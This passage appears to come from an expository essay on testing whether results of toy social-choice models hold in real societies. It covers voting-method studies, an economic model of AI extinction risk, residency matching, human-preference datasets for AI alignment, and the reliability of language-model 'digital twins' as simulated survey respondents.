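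Most of the rates in the study were between 0% and 5%. The highest rate in the main results came from the model with two camps on each of two issues. When each voter in that model had a 35% chance of ranking only their favourite, the method elected the candidate with the lowest utility 21% of the time. On the American ballots as voters cast them, the winner was the least popular candidate in at most 2 of the 401 elections on any measure McCune and Wilson could apply. One of the two was a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with a majority cycle.

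The real elections can't show whether the 21% figure is an artefact of an unrealistic model, because the figure concerns utility, which ballots don't record. Invented preferences exaggerate the problem of majority cycles, but they don't exaggerate every problem. The Scottish rate for last places is higher than any simulated rate in the table, probably because most of those elections had several winners and McCune and Wilson had to reduce them to three candidates.

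The second study is much larger. In 2024 and 2025, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) analysed about 4,000 real elections with ranked ballots, including some 2,000 political ones, and millions of simulated elections built from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. It concluded that Condorcet methods (which elect the Condorcet winner when there is one) and instant-runoff voting perform best of the methods it tested. The two almost always chose the same winner in the real elections, and Condorcet methods looked slightly better in the simulated ones.

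Other work with the same survey suggests why simulations might favour Condorcet methods. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz used the survey to build electorates for each state, and found that Condorcet methods elect much more moderate candidates than instant-runoff voting does. They placed voters on a line according to how strongly they identified with a party, and assumed that every voter ranked all four candidates and knew exactly where each stood. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, and allowed for incomplete ballots and less orderly rankings. With these changes, the difference in moderation between the two methods largely disappeared.

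The researchers disagreed because they made different assumptions about which question captures people's preferences and how people turn preferences into ballots. The survey has more than 50,000 respondents, so a small sample did not cause the disagreement, and resampling the respondents would not have revealed the effect of these assumptions.

Gaps in the data can also be harmless. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examined 110 real instant-runoff elections in which some ballots had run out of ranked candidates before the final round. Completing those ballots according to several models left the winner unchanged in 107 of the elections. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) acknowledges a harder problem, which is that voters and candidates might behave differently under another voting method. Ballots from instant-runoff elections are therefore weaker evidence about Condorcet methods than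 about instant-runoff voting, however many researchers collect.

### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

A simpler kind of robustness analysis changes one number and records how the conclusion responds. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction society should accept for faster economic growth from AI. Everyone in the model has the same utility function,

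u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1,

where c is consumption, with today's American average set to 1. The number γ measures the curvature of utility. When γ is larger, extra consumption adds less to the utility of someone who already has a lot. Being dead has a utility of 0, and ū makes life worth more than that.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10%/1% = 10 years of consumption. Jones puts its current value in the United States at about 6. This value rises as people get richer, and γ determines how fast. If γ is 1, the value is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high as today. If γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. Jones gives the results for curvatures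 of 1, 2 and 3, and the same formula gives the row for 1.5:

| Curvature γ | Final consumption | Years of using AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The acceptable risk falls by three-quarters between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, then changes much more slowly. If γ is 0.5, there is no stopping point, and society keeps using AI until extinction is almost certain. Averaging these answers, or reporting that most values of γ favour caution, would make no sense because the result would depend on which values the modeller chose to try.

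If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead, the threshold drops from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society should not use AI at all, whichever γ in the table is right. A researcher who tried different values of γ only at 2% risk would call the conclusion robust. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show which assumptions matter.

In a second version of the model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. If γ is 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption immediately. The case for caution therefore holds even under an absurdly optimistic assumption about growth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

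Trying one γ at a time also keeps everyone in the model identical. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. Suppose γ is 2, using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Someone who consumes twice the average would want to stop using AI immediately, while someone who consumes half the average would want to use it for 11 years and accept a total risk of 11%. They share the risk, so they can't both get what they want, and the table doesn't show this conflict at any value of γ.

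### A procedure for researchers

A researcher who wants to know whether a result depends on people's preferences could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim exactly, including how large an effect would count as the same result.
2. Try to prove it for every preference distribution. If there is a counterexample, find the feature that causes the failure, then add noise to see whether the failure survives.
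3. Test the claim on families of preferences that differ in that feature, and report each family's result separately instead of averaging them.
4. Replace the invented preferences with measured ones. Resample the respondents, then repeat the analysis with a different survey question and a different assumption about how people act on their preferences.
5. Change assumptions in pairs as well as one at a time, and report the values at which the conclusion flips.
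6. List the false assumptions that every version still shares, and look for evidence about the one most likely to change the result.

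## What evidence would show that a toy result holds in a real society?

To find out whether a model's assumptions are true of a particular society, researchers need evidence from outside the model. There are four main kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed preferences match measured ones | The result depends on an invented preference distribution | Whether people act on their preferences as the model assumes |
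| The mechanism appears in experiments with people | People don't respond in the way the model needs | Whether other forces outweigh it outside the laboratory |
| The model predicts cases that the modeller didn't use to build it | The modeller adjusted the model until it matched known cases | Whether it predicts them for the right reason |
| A field trial or natural experiment confirms the effect | Other forces in that place cancel the effect | Whether the effect would occur elsewhere |

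(A natural experiment is an event that happens to change conditions for some people and not for similar people, such as a law that applies on only one side of a border.)

Fehr and Schmidt's theory of fairness has some support of the first three kinds, since a preference distribution fitted to behaviour in the ultimatum game roughly predicted behaviour in the public goods game. Schelling's model of a single neighbourhood failed a test of the third kind when Easterly compared it with census data.

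The order is only a rough guide, because a small, badly run field trial can be weaker evidence than a good survey. Nobody can run a field trial of a catastrophe, but a model of a disastrous AI race can make milder predictions that researchers could check, such as how much safety testing a developer drops when a rival catches up.

### Why an effect may not travel

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a cause usually produces its effect only when certain other conditions, which she calls support factors, are present. One of her examples is class size. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that children learned more in smaller classes, and Tennessee had enough qualified teachers and suitable rooms for the experiment. When California cut class sizes across the state in the 1990s, it needed many more of both at once and didn't have enough, and the results were disappointing.

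Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, give a method for deciding when researchers can carry an effect over from an experiment to a population that they can only observe. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations may differ. If the populations differ only in how common each type of person is, the formula is simple:

effect in the new population = sum over all types of (effect on that type in the experiment) × (share of that type in the new population).

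Suppose a town sends letters to randomly chosen households, telling them how many of their neighbours are saving water in a drought. A survey beforehand found that half the households are willing to save water if others do. Among these households, the letter raises the share saving water by 30 percentage points. The other half pay little attention to their neighbours, and the letter raises the share saving water among them by only 2 points. The average effect is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 points.

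In a second town, only 20% of households are willing to save if others do. The formula predicts an effect of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 points, less than half as large.

Now suppose the towns differ in a way that nobody measured. The letters in the first town truthfully reported that 70% of neighbours were saving water, but in the second town the true figure is 30%. Households that save only if others do may stop when they learn this. If the letter lowers saving among them by 20 points, the average effect is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 2 = −2.4 points. The letter makes the shortage slightly worse, even though the survey measured everyone's preferences correctly.

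The two differences between the towns are probably connected, since a town with fewer people who follow their neighbours' example may also have fewer savers to report. When people respond to one another, the preference distribution affects how each type behaves as well as how many people are of each type, but the simple formula accounts only for the number of people.

Reweighting can also create an error. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a case where two populations have the same mix of ages but differ in how age affects something else that researchers measure. Similarly, the two towns might have the same preferences, but people in the second might be less willing to admit that they follow their neighbours. If only 20% of them admit it in the survey, the formula again predicts 7.6 points, but the right answer is still 16 if the letters report the same figure. To choose the right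 calculation, researchers have to know why the survey answers differ.

### Matching doctors to hospitals

Each year more than 20,000 people apply for hospital training posts in the United States through a central clearinghouse. After interviews, applicants and programs rank each other, and an algorithm searches for a stable matching, in which no applicant and program would both prefer each other to the match they got.

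In the mid-1990s many medical students believed that the algorithm matching them with hospitals favoured the hospitals, and some discussed misreporting their preferences. Theorists had already proved that this could work. Suppose two hospitals have one post each. Ana's first choice is hospital 1 and Ben's is hospital 2, but hospital 1 prefers Ben and hospital 2 prefers Ana. If the hospitals make the offers, Ana and Ben both get their second choice. But if Ana lists only hospital 1, she turns down hospital 2, which then makes an offer to Ben. He accepts, so hospital 1 offers its post to Ana, and both applicants get their first choice.

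A different problem is that couples who want jobs near each other can make a stable matching impossible. Suppose two hospitals have one post each, and a couple will take both posts or neither. Carla, who is single, would accept either post but prefers hospital 1. Hospital 1 prefers its half of the couple to Carla, and hospital 2 prefers Carla to its half. If the couple takes both posts, Carla has no job, so hospital 2 can hire her instead. The couple then leaves hospital 1 too, and Carla moves there. That leaves hospital 2 empty, so the couple can take both posts again.

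To find out how often such cases arise, Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, used the lists that applicants and programs had submitted in five different years. They compared the old algorithm, in which programs made most of the offers, with a new one in which applicants propose. For each algorithm, they calculated an upper limit on how many applicants could have gained by shortening their lists:

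| Year | Applicants | Matched differently by the two algorithms | Could gain under the old one | Could gain under the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 11 | 9 |

In the worst year, only about one applicant in a thousand could have gained. About 4% of applicants took part as couples, but both algorithms found a stable matching every time, as the clearinghouse had done every year since at least the mid-1970s.

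The problem might not have appeared in the lists if applicants had already misreported their preferences. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets with randomly drawn preferences, so that they knew the true ones. With 1,000 applicants who each ranked all 1,000 posts, more than 90% could get different jobs in different stable matchings, which leaves plenty of room for strategy. When each applicant ranked only 15 posts in a market of more than 10,000, the figure fell below 0.1%, close to the result from the real lists.

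Short lists therefore explain why misreporting so rarely helps. The lists are short because doctors can attend only so many interviews, a limit that earlier theory had left out. Assuming random preferences did not undermine the result, because similar preferences would have left even fewer chances to gain by misreporting. Including a realistic limit on interviews mattered more than making the preferences realistic.

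The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm in 1997. Its designers could rely on the result because they had almost everyone's rankings from the market where they meant to use it. Someone designing a market with many more couples or much longer lists would need to check again.

### What people want from AI

Data on people's preferences about AI are much less complete. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated the responses. Many conversations were deliberately about values or controversial subjects.

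People disagreed about which model was best. In the US sample, the most popular model was a person's first choice at most 45% of the time against three others chosen at random. (It would have been 25% if people had no preferences.) One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings also varied a lot between random groups of 100 participants.

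Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole tended to be better off than when a representative group of 100 chose, but nonwhite people were worse off.

The Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how much they disagree. But annotators picked a favourite from four responses rather than ranking them all, so the choices don't directly show whether majority preferences form a cycle.

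People's choices also depend on which responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the dataset, reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries. English answers from 21 language models fitted the values of only 41% of people, because the models nearly always gave secular answers that stressed self-expression. When researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Someone who wants a religious answer can't show it by choosing among four secular ones, so preferences estimated from such choices will look more alike than they are.

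### How much disagreement is noise?

Random choices have the opposite effect and make people look more different than they are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days, they preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

Suppose that 80% of the time, everyone picks the response they really prefer. Someone who makes the same comparison twice will then choose the same response 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two people with identical preferences will agree equally often. A developer who saw them disagree on the other 32% of comparisons might wrongly conclude that they needed different models. To estimate real disagreement, researchers have to compare how often people disagree with one another with how often they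 disagree with themselves. With only 75 comparisons, the measured agreement rate could easily be 10 points too high or too low.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency in larger datasets. It found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

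The figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, was 36%. This includes prompts that differed in meaning, so some of the changes in score were reasonable. Among prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

These inconsistencies may not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, a rater who scores every prompt 100 counts as perfectly consistent, so the measure of consistency could explain part of the link between consistency and high scores.

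*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses the answers that 2,057 people gave on two occasions to 49 questions about subjects other than AI. After allowing for the average answer to each question, about 55% of the variation came from stable differences in how particular people answered particular questions. Only 6% came from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and most of the rest was temporary. If preferences about AI vary in the same way, a model that sorts people along a single scale, such as strict to lenient, will miss most of their lasting differences.

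### Whose ratings train the model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of raters changes how a trained model behaves. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on different groups' ratings.

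Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were about 5 points higher when models were trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from white rather than Black participants. These effects were modest but fairly consistent across models.

How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by about 24 points, compared with 16 when they kept only the majority's rating of each response. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, which suggests the minority's ratings contain useful information. Using only responses on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by 4 points, but this may be because so few responses were left. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases, though that figure counts even a one-point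 difference on a five-point scale.

This experiment shows that the choice of raters can affect a model's behaviour, but not that people are better off with a model trained on their own group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, so "less toxic" means less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but their participants disagreed about what counts as toxic.

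All three datasets leave many people out. PRISM includes only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment has no annotators from Africa or East Asia. Ali and colleagues had too few conservatives, older people and members of gender minorities. The participants in all three did paid tasks online, so people without internet access are missing too.

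Researchers can correct for some of these gaps by weighting responses. If people over 60 make up 5% of a sample and 25% of the population, each of their responses can count five times as much. This helps only if the older people in the sample resemble those outside it, and older people who rate chatbots for money may not. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample.

### Testing a guarantee on real opinions

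A few studies have tried results from social choice theory on real groups. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for summarizing many people's opinions in a few statements that represent them fairly. With 100 people and five statements, the method assigns each statement to 20 people. It guarantees, for example, that if everyone in a group of 20 or more would rate the same statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them gets a statement that they rate 8 or higher.

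The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly predict how each person would rate any statement and can always write the best statement for a given group. Real language models can't do this, so the proof doesn't cover the system people would use. Fish and colleagues therefore tested that system. They collected written opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and used a language model to produce five statements. Then they recruited 100 other residents and matched them to the statements in equal groups. Of the second 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

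The second group had not supplied the opinions behind the statements, so this is evidence of the third kind. It shows that the method can work on a divisive subject despite an imperfect language model. But it doesn't directly test the guarantee, which requires only that one member of each group be satisfied. The guarantee could hold even if most people were unhappy. It could also fail when most people are happy, if 20 of them would have given a higher rating to a statement that the language model never wrote. The follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), reports that GPT-4o's limitations matter most when it writes new statements. The researchers partly compensate by having it produce many candidates.

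Fish and colleagues also describe a system by Tessler and colleagues that looks for one statement a whole group can accept. It writes several candidate statements, predicts how each person would rank them and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. This is a test on real groups, but it doesn't show which part of the system led people to prefer its statements. The language model may have written better than the mediators. To test the voting rule, researchers would have to keep the candidates the same and change only the rule for choosing among them.

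AI companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have also asked the public how AI systems should behave. Such exercises can test a theory if researchers state in advance what it predicts. For example, the theory of RLHF predicts that a single reward model will serve a minority badly on questions where the minority feels strongly and the majority barely cares. Researchers could find such questions with a survey, then randomly give people answers from either a model trained on everyone's judgments or one trained only on their own group's. People would rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the theory holds, the minority should gain much more than the majority from having a model trained on its own judgments. If the difference were small, the theory might still be correct, but developers would have less reason to worry about using a single reward model for those questions.

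## Can simulated populations of AI agents supply that evidence?

Surveys and field trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers propose running studies on language models instead of people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gives an early version of the argument. Language models contain a lot of information about society, and their creators have trained them to respond much as people would. A model given someone's life story may therefore answer as that person would. A thousand such simulated people could differ in far more ways than a few utility functions can express, and they could also talk to one another.

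### How to build a simulated population

1. Collect information about real people, which may be anything from a short list of demographic traits to a long interview.
2. Put one person's information into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer as that person. Researchers call the result a digital twin.
3. Ask the twin survey questions or have it play a game, and repeat for everyone else.
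4. If the agents will interact, give each one a memory. Before an agent acts, the software adds relevant memories to its prompt. From time to time, the model also draws general conclusions from its memories and makes plans.
5. Pass each agent's words and actions on to the agents they affect, and run the simulation for as many rounds as needed.
6. Compare the results with what real people do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated town where 25 agents formed relationships, spread news and organized group activities. Without memory retrieval and regular reflection, the agents stopped behaving coherently within hours of simulated time. Later simulations have had up to a million agents.

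### A thousand interviewed people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of digital twins. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. They did both again two weeks later, and their consistency between the two rounds is the benchmark for the simulations.

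In a 2026 revision of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each person without seeing the answers it had to predict:

| Prediction based on | Survey answers matched | Average error in games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
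| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best simulation matched people's answers 92% as often as people matched their own when asked again. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so the improvement over that baseline is more informative than the 92%. Interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, but demographic traits closed hardly any of it.

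In the economic games, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The games included the public goods game and other tests of the social preferences that matter in models of cooperation. The simulated players chose too much like a rational player maximizing earnings, and the interviews did not correct this. A researcher who used these simulations to avoid assuming selfishness would partly reintroduce that assumption.

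Three of the paper's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. The study's design, data collection and initial analyses came before the company's founding.

### Harder tests

Another set of twins used more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions again. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only 0.20. Accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for a model that had no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers.

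Two simulations can be equally accurate but differ in how well their answers correlate with people's real ones. Suppose two people rate their feeling of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. One simulation gives both a 3, and another gives them 3 and 5. Both are wrong by 1 point for each person, but only the second shows who feels more in control. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured individuals.

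The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues note that asking ten people at random would give an error of about the same size.

Park and colleagues may have got better results because their survey questions were closer to the information the model already had. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about new situations. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these did not do better overall.

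Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

Simulations have done better at predicting which experimental treatments work. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a test in which GPT-4's predictions closely tracked the real average effects in 70 experiments with representative American samples. But *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) finds that agents reproduce the size of an effect much less reliably than its direction. Even the direction can be wrong. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, people showed no significant effect, but simulations based on demographic traits showed a significant positive effect and those based on survey answers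 showed a significant negative one.

### Too little variety

Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 94% of outcomes. Park and colleagues measured this and several related distortions:

| | Demographic traits only | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
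| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

A simulation that modestly understates how much opinions vary can lose most of a minority. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 23 people in 1,000 are more than two standard deviations below the average. A simulation with the right average but only 0.70 of the spread will have just 2 in 1,000 below that point, and one with 0.87 of the spread will have 11. The missing people may be the ones who matter most, like the one fair-minded player among selfish ones in Fehr and Schmidt's example. A simulation that leaves them out has nearly the same fault as a model with homogeneous preferences, but the fault is harder to notice because every agent has a different name and life story.

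Language models also vary less than people in their strategic choices. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra points. People chose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, but language models almost always chose 19 or 20.

Simulations can understate disagreement overall while exaggerating the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), part of the Pew report, found that simulated respondents exaggerated group differences and made some answers look nearly universal. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of another support a policy. If a model gives each person the most common answer in their party, simulated support will be 100% and 0%. This removes the minority within each party and widens the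 gap between the parties from 20 points to 100.

The extra correlation between answers could also make majority cycles look rarer than they are. Leaving ties aside, cycles can't occur if voters' opinions all lie along one line and each voter prefers the closer of any two options. Simulated voters whose opinions mostly vary along one dimension would therefore be a poor substitute for the missing human data on how often preferences over AI responses form cycles.

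Newer models won't necessarily solve this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the training that turns models into assistants consistently made them worse at matching human behaviour, and that the decline was larger in newer generations. Park and colleagues also found little loss of spread with the older GPT-4o when they gave it only demographic traits. Training a model on people's answers can help. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews and answers matched 75.2% of survey answers and reduced most of the distortions further. But this requires human answers to the same questions that researchers want the model to answer.

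### Layout and remembered results

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They told the agents to be strategic and maximize their payoff, and varied only whether this description was a paragraph, a list or a table. One change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points but another model's by 1 point, so researchers can't assume that a check on one model covers the others.

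A simulation may also match people because the model's training data described the study. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is preselected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a new one. A simulation that reproduces cooperation in the public goods game, or segregation in a Schelling-style city, could likewise be repeating published results from the training data, so new experiments are much better tests than famous ones.

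### What are a model's preferences?

Researchers can say that a simulated person prefers one thing to another only if the model's choices follow some order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking seven models to make the same choices many times.

Suppose a model gives each option a single score and chooses between options with some noise. If it chooses A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, it should choose A over C at least as often. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order of the options fixed. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car scenario, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

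A model that switches between several consistent rankings could produce this pattern, just as three consistent voters can produce a majority cycle. Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings to each model's choices. In most cases, these rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

They also fitted rankings to people's choices about the runaway car. About 59% of the choices came from a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% came from one that protected people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the majority's. Gemma 3 12B had about two, but neither resembled the main human ones. So a model's answers can vary without reflecting how people differ.

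Several rankings don't always mean several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, it put Denver third in some rankings and 41st in its main one, which shows confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues use "preferences" only to describe behaviour, and they acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could also produce the pattern.

### A promising method or an old problem made worse?

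Anthis and colleagues think researchers can overcome the main problems with these simulations. The problems include lack of diversity, excessive agreeableness, and models reaching human-like answers in ways unlike human thinking. They recommend giving models richer information about people and training them on social science data. In their view, simulations are already useful for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

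*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) is more pessimistic. Agent-based models simulate many interacting individuals, and Schelling's chessboard was one of the first. Critics have long complained that the agents are too simple and that modellers rarely check the results properly against real data. Language models make the agents more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that using them makes the results harder to check, because nobody can see why a language model gives a particular answer. Many of the papers they reviewed relied only on people's judgments of whether the agents behaved believably.

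Other researchers found the error in Bruch and Mare's segregation model because they could write the simulation again. But nobody can rebuild Claude or GPT-5.2 from a published description, and a company may change a model between two runs of a study.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses. The evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite mostly concerns simulated people who answer alone. Even very accurate answers wouldn't show that a thousand simulated people living together would behave like a thousand real people, since small errors can grow as agents respond to one another. Larooij and Törnberg's objection is strongest against using a simulated society to explain why something happens, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

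### What a match with human data allows

If a simulation matches people on a sample of questions, researchers have some reason to trust it on similar questions for similar people. They need separate checks before using it to estimate the size of an effect, the views of a small group or the results of interaction. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) treats a match in the direction of an effect as support for the simulation only in that task and setting, and a reversal as a reason to study people directly. Ye and colleagues would require more checks for claims about causes than for exploratory work, and the most for policy advice.

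A simulation of a situation that has never occurred, such as life alongside AI systems far more capable than people, cannot be checked against human data. It is another toy model, with assumptions that are harder to inspect.

Simulated answers can also supplement human ones, an approach studied in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated twins support a policy. Researchers ask 100 of the real people and find that 60% support it, compared with 68% of their twins. They can subtract this 8-point error from the 70% and estimate support at 62%. This helps more when the twins' answers correlate more strongly with those of the people they simulate. At best, with unlimited twins and optimal weighting, a correlation of 0.2 makes 100 real answers only about as informative as 104, while a correlation of 0.7 makes them about as informative as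 196.

### When AI agents are the subject

Researchers may instead want to know how AI agents will treat one another, as in the experiments on cheating and AI races described earlier. The agents then don't need to resemble people, because they are the population being studied. If a company deploys thousands of copies of one model, a simulation in which they all behave alike may be accurate. Ye and colleagues' finding that cooperation can depend on a prompt's layout, which counts against using agents to simulate people, is useful here because it identifies a risk in real agents that their developers need to know about.

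The results still may not transfer, because deployed agents may have different instructions, tools and incentives from those in the experiment. But researchers can reduce these differences by testing the same agents under more realistic conditions. To study the mixed society that Miller asked about, they could put real people and AI agents in the same experiment instead of simulating the people.
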